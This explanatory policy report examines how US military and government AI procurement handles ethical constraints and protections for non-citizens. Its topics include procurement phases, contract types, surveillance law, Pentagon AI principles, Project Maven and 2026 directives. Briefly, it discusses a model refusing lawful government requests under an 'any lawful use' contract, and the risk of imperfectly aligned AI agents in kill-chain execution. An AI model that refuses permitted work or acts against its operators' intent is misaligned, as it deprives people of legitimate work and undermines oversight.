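# How government and military AI procurement specifies ethical constraints and protections for non-citizens

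## How an ethical constraint gets into a government AI contract, and whom the law protects

Ministries, armed forces and public agencies buy most of the artificial intelligence (AI) they use from private companies, through government procurement. Ordinary procurement rules deal with price, fair competition and whether the product works. An AI system that picks people out of surveillance data, suggests targets to a commander or scores a visa application also raises the question of what the buyer may do with it, and to whom. Sometimes a ministry publishes ethical principles to answer this. The supplier may also have a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its model, and the two sides sometimes argue over whether that policy applies to a government.

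Such limits would often protect non-citizens, meaning people who are not citizens of the state that buys or uses the system, whether they are abroad or inside its borders. A foreigner under surveillance, a civilian in a war zone and a migrant at a border did not sign the contract and cannot vote out the government that did. Their protection under it depends partly on how the government buys the system and partly on the underlying law, which distinguishes insiders from outsiders differently for different purposes.

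### The six phases of a purchase

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) divide a typical military purchase into six phases. They discuss the second and fifth in most detail as points where ethical principles can be introduced. The points given below for the other four phases follow from their more general advice.

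1. Assessment of operational requirements. The armed force works out what it lacks. This is the only point at which the broadest constraint is cheap, because officials can still conclude that they should not have the system, or that something without AI would do the job. They can also ask whether their forces could realistically use it within the law.
2. Specification of technical requirements. Officials turn the need into requirements, which are statements of what the delivered system must do, ideally ones that a tester can check. "Respect civilians" is not a requirement in this sense. A maximum rate at which the software may label civilian vehicles as military ones, measured on an agreed set of images, could be.
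3. Exploration of supplier options and solicitation of tenders. The buyer can publish what it expects on error rates, documentation and testing, so that firms design for it or stay away.
4. Evaluation, negotiation and selection. The buyer tests the suppliers' claims, if it has the staff to do so, and the two sides bargain over terms. A supplier's usage policy meets the customer's wishes here.
5. Contract and delivery management. The contract fixes what the supplier must deliver and prove, who answers for which failures, and which documents the supplier must hand over for legal review.
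6. Review. The buyer checks how the system has performed and decides what to change.

This sequence suits aircraft better than software. Goussac and Boulanin note that with AI the phases often overlap and repeat, because the supplier keeps retraining and updating the product. A limit that held in the phase four tests may not hold in the version soldiers use a year later.

Alongside these phases, Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal check. Any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Goussac and Boulanin treat this as the key international obligation on military buyers, but they also show why it covers less AI than one might expect. It binds only the states that joined the Protocol. The United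 States did not, although the US Defense Department (which the government rebranded as the Department of War in 2025) reviews new weapons under its own policy. The Protocol also leaves "new" undefined, so it is unclear which software updates to a reviewed system require another review. Nor does every military use of AI count as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Decision-support systems, which analyse data and suggest options such as possible targets to a human who decides, are a borderline case.

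### Speed, competition and late requirements

Goussac and Boulanin warn that officials who leave ethical principles out of the specification may find it difficult to "retrofit" them. By the time they try, the supplier has chosen its data, built the interface and quoted a price. Goussac and Boulanin don't estimate the cost of late changes, so the claim rests on general experience with engineering projects, but there is no obvious reason AI would be an exception.

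Officials, however, are under pressure to buy AI quickly. The US Air Force's F-35 fighter took from the mid-1990s to 2011 to get from concept to first delivery. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two US defence technology companies, told a committee of the British House of Commons that AI product timelines are measured in weeks or months. Governments are trying to move faster. In 2023 the US Defense Department launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, a process that normally takes several years. Ukraine lets military units buy directly from an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products. Those products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review first, though Goussac and Boulanin could find few details of how it works.

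One quick way for a military to buy AI is to choose a finished commercial product. In an earlier essay for SIPRI, Goussac pointed out that this gives the military less control over design, development and testing, which raises the risk of fielding something that is unsafe or does not meet its needs. The military also has fewer chances to write its own requirements, because the supplier has already made most of the relevant decisions.

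Competition also makes it harder for a company to insist on a restriction, because a rival may offer the government a contract without it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff to expect at least one competitor that would in effect offer the government whatever it wanted. A company can sometimes secure restrictions if the buyer badly wants its particular model, but a buyer with several comparable offers has little reason to accept the strictest terms.

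Goussac and Boulanin think procurement can be both fast and responsible. Closer talks with suppliers could force officials to explain why they need a system at all, and each round of delivery could require a named person to approve the next step. This is a recommendation more than a finding. Their nearest example, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 procurement model, adds expert checks at the start of a programme, but they acknowledge that it does not specify how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI enter the process.

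The two researchers found that it "remains difficult to establish" how states carry out these commitments within their faster procurement processes. They reviewed public statements, policy documents and the research literature, held a closed workshop, and interviewed selected government officials and other experts. Their case studies cover Ukraine, the United States and Britain, which they do not present as typical. They do not list contracts among their material, and outsiders cannot check what participants said in the closed workshop. Two specialists with access to officials could not trace how ministries get from principles to purchases, and members of the public have much less information to work with. This does not show that ministries ignore their principles.

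### Four places where a constraint can sit

An ethical constraint on an AI system can appear in the law, the customer's policy, the contract or the system itself. The same constraint, such as a ban on mass surveillance, has a different strength in each.

When an ethical constraint is written into law, only a legislature can change it, or, for a treaty, the states that joined. Courts, regulators and inspectors can enforce it, and it applies whichever company wins the tender. But coverage is incomplete, because legislatures move slowly, many military uses of AI have no statute of their own, and people outside the group a statute protects usually have no standing to invoke it.

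A customer's policy is a ministry's directive or list of ethical principles. The minister or a senior official can change it, often without a vote and sometimes without notice, as the Defense Department's leadership did with its January 2026 memorandum on AI. The chain of command enforces the policy. A soldier who breaks it may face discipline, but neither a supplier nor a foreign civilian can normally sue over a breach.

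Formally, both parties must agree to change a contract, and only they can enforce it. This limit on enforcement is a large part of what Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, objects to in "regulation by contract". She argues that bilateral deals with single vendors now set rules on surveillance and weapons that statutes should set. If a clause forbids surveillance of a group, members of that group can't sue to enforce it. If the government breaks the clause and the supplier stays silent, for commercial reasons or because it never finds out, no one enforces it.

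The fourth place for a constraint is the system itself. Technical safeguards are limits built into or around a model, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring. If the supplier hosts the model on its own servers, it can tighten or loosen them from one day to the next. If the customer runs a copy on its own closed network, much of that control passes to the customer. As Tillipman grants, safeguards can stop a forbidden use as it occurs, which written rules cannot do. But they are crude, and a filter checking a request to match names against phone records may be unable to tell whether the names belong to suspected bombers or to journalists.

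Two of these places can conflict. For example, a contract may allow "any lawful use", which lets the government use a system for every purpose the law allows, whatever the supplier's usage policy says. If the model then refuses a lawful request, Tillipman regards the question of which provision controls as unresolved. A contract can also incorporate rules from the other places by having the customer promise to follow existing law and its own policies. This shifts interpretation to the government, which reads the law first and acts on its reading, even though the clause looks like an extra limit. The limit also changes whenever the government rewrites its policy, unless the parties fix the incorporated rules as of a certain date.

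### Contract types and disputes

In the United States a supplier's position in a quarrel depends heavily on the kind of agreement it signed. Tillipman distinguishes three routes.

The default clauses in a standard contract come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases. The government can end the contract for its own convenience and order changes, powers that no private customer has. In return, the supplier gets protections, including a disputes process under the Contract Disputes Act. A supplier that objects typically has to keep performing and bring its claim later, and the usual remedy is money.

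An other transaction agreement falls outside those standard rules, and the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to it. The parties can copy the standard disputes process, write their own or leave disputes unaddressed, so a well-advised supplier could in principle negotiate a stronger position than the standard contract offers, including a right to suspend service. A supplier could also end up with no usable remedy. Much of the reporting on the Defense Department's deals with leading AI companies describes agreements of this type, but the full texts are not public, and Tillipman makes her analysis conditional on that reporting.

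The third route is through an integrator, a company that builds another firm's model into its own platform and sells the platform to the government. Anthropic's Claude reached classified US networks this way, inside Palantir's software. The model's developer has a commercial agreement with the integrator, and the integrator has a separate agreement with the government, so a restriction may appear in one agreement but not the other.

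Suppose a developer learns that an agency is using its model to sort a foreign population's messages, which the developer believes a clause forbids. Under a standard contract, it would normally keep supplying the model and file a claim, and it might wait months or years for a decision. Under an other transaction agreement, its options would depend on the terms it negotiated. If it sold through an integrator, the government may never have promised it anything, and its complaint would be against a business partner that wants to keep the government as a customer. Termination is formally possible in all three cases, but it would withdraw the model entirely, and only after the agency had sorted the messages. Tillipman also cites Washington Post reporting that the administration would use government powers to keep a model that commanders had come to depend on. The people whose messages were sorted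 would have no part in any of these proceedings.

### Whom US surveillance law protects

Many contract terms refer to existing law, so whom they protect depends on whom that law covers. The most important example is the US surveillance rules, which distinguish between people mainly by citizenship, residence and location.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the people" against unreasonable searches and seizures. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that it did not apply to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. American agents had searched them without a US warrant while he was in a US jail on drug charges. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the Court that "the people" means those who belong to the national community or have otherwise developed sufficient connection with the country, and that a few days in custody did not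 create such a connection. Justice Anthony Kennedy supplied the fifth vote but did not rely on the phrase "the people"; he thought a warrant requirement impractical abroad. Rehnquist's reasoning is therefore less solid than the result. Non-citizens who live in the United States generally do have Fourth Amendment protection, though Rehnquist's opinion left some doubt about those without lawful status.

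The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 set up a special court to approve surveillance for intelligence purposes. Congress drafted the act to exclude foreigners abroad (House Intelligence Committee, 2023). By 2008 many foreign targets were using American internet providers, and Congress added section 702. Under that section, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification with procedures for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The court approves the certification for up to a year. The government can then order providers to help it collect the communications of non-US persons whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. No judge reviews individual targets. A US person is a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a company, according to a fact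 sheet from House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026). The government can therefore use section 702 to target a German in Berlin, but not a German with a US green card, wherever she is.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy news site anoni.net, reports an official estimate of 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those targets, and almost all of the political argument is about these Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes a February 2025 ruling in which a federal district court became the first to hold that the government needs a warrant to search the collected data using a US person's name or address, unless an exception applies. The case was on appeal when the paper was written. KIOS's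 *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports that the renewal bill the House of Representatives passed in April 2026 added lawyers' approval and written justifications for searches of Americans' information. Neither the ruling nor the bill's search rules would protect foreign targets.

The Senate did not take up that bill, and section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because the law's transition rules let existing authorizations remain in effect until they expire. The court had approved a new one in March, which the Brennan Center for Justice calculates will last until 17 March 2027. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026) in Banner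 and Backbone, a newsletter that relays The Intercept's reporting. Members of both parties want to revive the section before the new Congress sits, possibly through the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November they had not settled whether that bill would include it.

If Congress does nothing, foreigners abroad could gain protection. The government would generally need an individual court order, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, for surveillance it previously conducted under section 702. Two Senate committee chairmen have already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

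Executive orders already govern much of the field. Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, is the general charter for US intelligence agencies and the basis for much of their collection outside the United States. It requires the agencies to follow procedures approved by the Attorney General when they handle information about US persons, but it has no comparable scheme for everyone else. Joe Biden's Order 14086 of October 2022 partly filled this gap. It limits signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, to listed objectives and to what is necessary and proportionate, and it extends these safeguards to people of every nationality. However, only people from states that the Attorney General has designated can use the order's redress process, which ends at a new Data Protection Review Court inside the executive branch. The designated states include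 the European Union's members but not most of the countries where the United States has fought wars.

Order 14086 exists largely because of trade. It underpins the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, which lets companies move personal data across the Atlantic after the EU's top court struck down two earlier arrangements. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reports critics' objection that the protection rests on an order rather than legislation. A president can revoke an order with a signature. The framework's other supports have also weakened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how the complaints process works, lost its quorum in January 2025 when it lost three of its five members, according to *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026). *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (Mondaq,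 2026) explains that the Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will in June 2026, and that the EU had relied on the agency's independence when it approved the framework. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, lost a challenge to the framework in the EU's General Court and has appealed.

Even so, US and European officials told a conference in November 2026 that the Data Privacy Framework remained valid, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. This suggests that the order on which the framework depends was still in force.

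The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see and correct the records that federal agencies keep about them, restricts how agencies disclose those records, and allows lawsuits. But it defines an "individual" as a US citizen or a lawful permanent resident, so an asylum seeker or a student on a visa has no rights under it, even if an agency's software is making decisions about that person. The Judicial Redress Act of 2015 opened some of these lawsuits to citizens of designated countries, chiefly for records that their governments share for law enforcement.

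### Law that does not turn on citizenship

Under the law of armed conflict, the international law that governs the conduct of war, people's protection from attack depends on what they are doing rather than on their nationality. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not attack civilians who take no direct part in the fighting, and must take feasible precautions to spare them. The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the fullest version of these rules, but both accept the core of them as customary law. The Fourth Geneva Convention's main protections for people in the hands of a warring party or an occupying power go to those who are *not* its nationals, which reverses the usual preference for a state's own citizens.

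This gives civilians limited protection. The law permits an attack that will predictably kill civilians, as long as the expected loss is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. A targeting system could comply fully and still contribute to many deaths. Enforcement lies with the armed forces themselves, national prosecutors and occasionally international courts, and victims can rarely start a case on their own.

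Human rights treaties protect everyone within a state's jurisdiction, citizen or not, but states disagree about whether that jurisdiction covers what their soldiers and spies do abroad. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights refers to individuals within a state's territory "and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long read this as requiring both, so that the treaty doesn't apply outside a state's territory. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant said in 2004 that it covers anyone within a state's power or effective control. The International Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion that year about Israel's conduct in the occupied Palestinian territory, though Israel, like the United States, rejects that reading.

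Britain and the EU's member states also answer to the European Court of Human Rights, which has ruled inconsistently on when people abroad fall within a state's jurisdiction. In 2001 it refused to hear a case brought by relatives of people killed when NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade, because the victims were not within the bombing states' jurisdiction. Ten years later it held that Iraqis killed by British soldiers during security operations in Basra were within British jurisdiction. In a 2021 judgment on Georgia and Russia, it excluded the active phase of fighting from jurisdiction, but it took a wider view of Russian attacks in a 2025 judgment on Ukraine. The Court has been clearer on surveillance. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), two men who lived outside Britain complained that British intelligence might have intercepted their messages. The Court held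 that any interception and searching would have taken place in Britain, so the complaint fell within British jurisdiction even though neither man was there.

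## The US Defense Department: from ethical principles to "any lawful use"

The US Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, earlier than most armed forces, and spent the next four years trying to turn them into instructions for the officials who buy and test systems. In January 2026 its leadership told those officials to buy models without supplier restrictions. Very little of what it wrote in either period is law, so it could change direction by memorandum.

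### Five principles and their route into contracts

The principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, then chaired. The board consulted for 15 months and delivered a proposal in October 2019. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted a revised version the following February. It has five parts:

- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
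- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how developers built it, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers design systems to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can switch off one that misbehaves.

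Esper's wording on bias was weaker than the board's. The board had proposed avoiding bias in both combat and non-combat systems that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons", but the adopted version drops the reference to harm. Either wording could arguably cover a foreign civilian whom a classifier mistakes for a fighter, but the board clearly had that kind of injury in mind.

None of the five principles is a requirement that a tester could check. "Reliable" comes closest, because it requires officials to define a use and test the system within it. The Defense Innovation Unit, the department's office for buying commercial technology, made an early attempt to make the others as concrete. Its responsible AI guidelines of November 2021 include one worksheet each for planning, development and deployment. During planning, the team states the task and how it will measure success, names the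 people accountable for the data and the system, works out whom the system might harm, and prepares a way to return to the old method if the system fails. In the later worksheets, the team records who may change the model, how others can audit its outputs, and whether it still suits its task once it is in use.

The unit used the guidelines in its own prototype projects, where suppliers worked through the questions with government programme managers. These suppliers had a practical reason to cooperate, since the managers influenced whether the project went ahead. The guidelines did not bind suppliers elsewhere in the department.

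In June 2022 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved an implementation pathway that assigned a long list of tasks to named offices. One task was to draft standard contract language giving the government independent testing, documentation and training from the supplier, continued monitoring of performance, adequate rights to data, and a remedy if officials could not use the product in line with the principles. This was the part of the plan that could have bound suppliers generally, but a supplier would have no duty under a clause until it appeared in that supplier's contract. In November 2023 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the department's central AI office, published the responsible AI toolkit, a voluntary set of assessments, risk guides and software tools that project teams could adapt.

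The principles therefore bound the department's own staff as policy. Suppliers owed only what their contracts contained, though some of the policy still reached them indirectly. In Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Defense Contracting*, lawyers advise contractors that the responsible AI frameworks already shape contract requirements, even where a tender has no AI clause. Officials ask what data the developer will use for training, whether anyone can audit the model, and what happens if retraining changes it after the award. A company that exaggerates its answers risks a claim under the False Claims Act, which penalises firms that deceive the government to get paid. That risk gives the principles on traceability and reliability some force, but it does not limit what the customer does with a system that works as promised.

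In June 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no firm plan or timetable for producing any. The Army, Navy and Air Force had no such guidance either, although officials in the services said it would help them. Officials therefore had much more guidance on what the department's ethical principles meant than on how to write them into contracts. The GAO also collected advice from 13 private companies on what to consider when buying AI, and made four recommendations, which the department accepted. A year earlier, it had found gaps in the department's plans for an inventory of its AI projects.

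### Human judgment under Directive 3000.09

The department's Directive 3000.09 has set firmer rules for autonomous weapons since 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Hicks signed the current version in January 2023.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise the judgment beforehand, by deciding where and for how long a weapon may search for a certain type of target. The directive does not define "appropriate", and its meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation.

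The testing rules are more concrete. Developers and testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the engagement or ask the operator for further input. The 2023 version also requires any AI in the weapon to be consistent with the five principles.

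Most weapons that fall under the definition need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Some systems are exempt, including certain supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

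The directive addresses officials, but a company that wants to sell an autonomous weapon has to design it to pass these reviews. The department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress because, as Rosen points out in *Expert Comment*, it is internal policy and not statute. Congress has mainly asked for information, requiring the department to notify it of changes to the directive and report each year on approvals and waivers.

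In June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on AI in military and intelligence agencies. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, it gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The article says the update could radically change the American approach. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions.

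A revision of the department's targeting doctrine suggests that officials are leaning toward more autonomous systems. The department approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg journalists who reviewed it. The drafters expect a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and write that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine's passages concern the future and the official was describing the present.

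The directive's senior review mostly does not cover decision-support software. If a program proposes a target and an officer approves it, the program is not an autonomous weapon, however little time the officer has to check. Rosen notes that armed forces have already used AI to generate targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and argues that neither policy nor law has dealt adequately with the harm to civilians. The best-known American system of this kind grew out of Project Maven.

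### Project Maven and its suppliers

The department started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video, because its analysts could not watch all the footage. Google supplied software and expertise through a subcontract with ECS Federal. When the work became public in 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against it and some resigned. That June, Google's managers told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

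Google then published its own AI principles. It promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". The surveillance promise would have covered foreigners as well as Americans, because it referred to international norms rather than US law. The department never had to accept that promise as a contract term, and Google removed both promises in February 2025.

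After Google withdrew, other companies took on the work, and Palantir became the most important of them. Its Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a shared map, marks possible targets and helps staff pass them to the units that could strike them. The Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system in May 2024, and the department raised the ceiling by $795 million a year later.

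Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Such figures could be used to turn "reliable" into a specific requirement, with a minimum accuracy for each kind of terrain and weather. The reported figures are old for software that developers keep updating, and they measure accuracy in identifying tanks, not in recognising that a building is a school. The department has not published comparable figures for errors about civilians.

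Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic's Claude, running inside the Maven Smart System, was generating proposed targets during the 2026 campaign against Iran. Google could leave Maven in 2018 with little harm to itself or the project. But by early 2026 the department relied heavily on Claude, and when Anthropic refused to drop two prohibitions, the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

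### What commercial firms want from a defence contract

Google's exit encouraged the idea that AI companies avoid the military on moral grounds. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, examined the question more broadly. Bowne surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of different sizes, locations and levels of experience with the department, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. The survey covered contract terms, barriers to entry, whether respondents trusted the department to use AI ethically, and whether they were comfortable with lethal uses of their technology.

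Bowne concluded that the firms saw the department as an attractive customer despite its contracting methods. They liked flexible, negotiated agreements that were quick to award and let them develop a product in stages with the customer. They disliked fixed requirements and regulations with no equivalent in the commercial market. Bowne's main recommendation was that the department use other transaction agreements more widely. He also recommended that it work with industry, academia and international partners on an ethical framework for AI.

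The findings complicate the story of Silicon Valley's reluctance to work with the military, but they warrant some caution. Firms willing to answer a long survey about defence contracts may be friendlier to defence than those that aren't. Bowne was serving in the US military, and he finished the work before large language models became a major military purchase. He studied how to attract companies, so his work is less useful on how to constrain them or the customer.

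His recommendation also has a drawback for anyone who wants ethical limits. The firms wanted fewer fixed requirements, but those requirements make principles testable. An other transaction agreement may contain no ethical limits if neither side raises the subject during negotiations.

### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders a new AI strategy in a six-page memorandum with a separate classified annex (Department of War, 2026). He told them to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he redefined responsible AI.

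Under the new definition, officials must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers. The definition also covers suppliers' restrictions. Hegseth wrote that the department must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services, and told the central AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

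The memorandum neither repeals nor mentions the five principles, but its other orders could weaken them in practice. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive "non-statutory requirements", and Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas in which officials must eliminate blockers. The principles, Directive 3000.09 and the department's legal review of new weapons all rest on policy rather than statute, so the memorandum's plain wording leaves many of the safeguards developed since 2012 open to waiver. Hegseth did not say that the board would waive any of these, and it has no power over statutes or the law of armed conflict.

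He also required suppliers to be able to deliver their latest models to the department within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". That leaves little time to test a new model for each military use, as the "reliable" principle requires, unless much of the testing is automatic or happens before release.

Hegseth acknowledged a trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how far a system does what its developers and users intend. The unclassified text has no estimate of either risk. The same memorandum launches a project on AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An imperfectly aligned system could there contribute to the death of people who have no say in the trade-off, which makes his view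 harder to accept than it would be for office software.

The department's case rests mainly on competition. Commercial models improve within months, and Hegseth argued that a military using old ones would lose its lead over adversaries. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering, as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era". In a speech on 12 January, quoted in a legal commentary on LexBlog, Hegseth said that responsible AI meant truthful systems "employed securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department". In June, the administration added an argument about command. The White House promised responsible use and clear lines of accountability in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11, and Gokmen (2026), in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*,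 reports a requirement that outside entities get prior approval before they disable, degrade or modify a system that troops depend on.

The point about command is serious. An officer in the middle of an operation needs to know that a supplier will not switch off the software, and few people would want a company's managers to decide which lawful orders an army may carry out. The argument is weaker against limits that both sides agreed to before the operation, because those would not surprise the officer.

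Tillipman objects that Hegseth treated governance requirements as obstacles to deployment. She also reads his preference for unrestricted models as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. On that reading, a model trained to refuse certain lawful requests would be unwelcome even if its supplier had signed an "any lawful use" clause. In the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, a critic named Dalton says that Hegseth's 90-day deadline for objectivity benchmarks is unrealistic. Dalton also fears that the clause, together with the AI office's power to release data, would end data ownership inside the department, because contractors might claim the right to any lawful use of intelligence data. This is an odd reading of an order about the government's use of models, but Hegseth never set out the clause's wording, which would determine whose uses it covers.

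### The missing standard clause

The 180 days ended on 8 July 2026, and the department does not appear to have published a standard "any lawful use" clause. LexBlog's early commentary said the language had not yet been publicly released. Officials may have sent a text to contracting officers without publishing it, or may still be negotiating the wording case by case. Hegseth's order has affected individual negotiations, but companies preparing bids, members of Congress and outside lawyers have no public model text to study.

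The department can publish contract clauses on AI, and Congress can require it to. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the department issued contract language on the truthfulness and neutrality of model outputs in October 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) reports that the annual defence law for 2026 orders the department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write it into its procurement regulations. That framework deals with threats such as tampering and poisoned training data, but Congress has not ordered an equivalent for the five principles.

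In the meantime, NSPM-11 puts further pressure on suppliers. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system. They must also, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" and then uses its own filters to enforce a restriction might conflict with both provisions.

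### What foreigners get

Most people whom an American targeting system might misidentify are foreigners. The department's main programme for protecting them began after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan a year later, and the department made it standing policy through an instruction in December 2023. Commands were to add specialist staff, study the civilian population before operations, guard against misidentifying targets, and investigate and respond to harm. Congress wrote a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law.

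Unlike the surveillance laws, the programme protected people regardless of nationality. It did so through the chain of command, and even the condolence payments that Congress allows are at the department's discretion. The programme placed no general duty on software suppliers, although its findings on why troops mistake civilians for fighters would have been a good basis for test requirements.

In March 2025 news organisations reported that the department was moving to close the offices that ran the programme. The department cannot abolish a centre that Congress created, but it can leave one with few staff and little influence, and it is unclear how far the 2023 instruction still guides operations. The April 2026 targeting doctrine still addresses civilian harm, with new material that a Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg was a key update. NDTV notes that the doctrine came weeks after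 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. The doctrine also states that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide any.

The Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security was more specific. It accompanied a presidential memorandum, often called NSM-25, and listed things that agencies must not do with AI. Several entries mattered to non-citizens:

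- An agency could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum and refugee claims.
- It could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff who were responsible for the estimate.
- It could not use AI to infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone.
- It could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised rights protected by the Constitution and US law, which offered much less to foreigners abroad.

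For another group of high-impact uses, officials had to assess risks, test systems and keep humans in charge. These rules applied to agencies, and AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, a database entry on the parent memorandum, classifies that document as addressing mainly government and not the private sector. The prohibitions would have affected a supplier only when an agency wrote them into its specifications, and a foreigner wronged by an agency could not have enforced them in court.

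*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, which existed to carry out NSM-25. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* likewise describes the new directive as revoking certain Biden-era restrictions. The directive extends beyond the armed forces. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to the Secretary of Homeland Security, among others, whose department handles many immigration decisions.

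According to Mondaq's summary, the replacement also prohibits censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias and conducting "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The summary describes the privacy and civil liberties rules that commanders must answer for as protecting Americans. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy advocacy group, dismisses the assurances on rights as lip service. That judgment may be too harsh for US persons, whose constitutional and statutory rights back the assurances. For a foreigner abroad, a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little protection, because US law permits so much surveillance of foreigners.

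## The British Ministry of Defence: what suppliers are told about ethics and law

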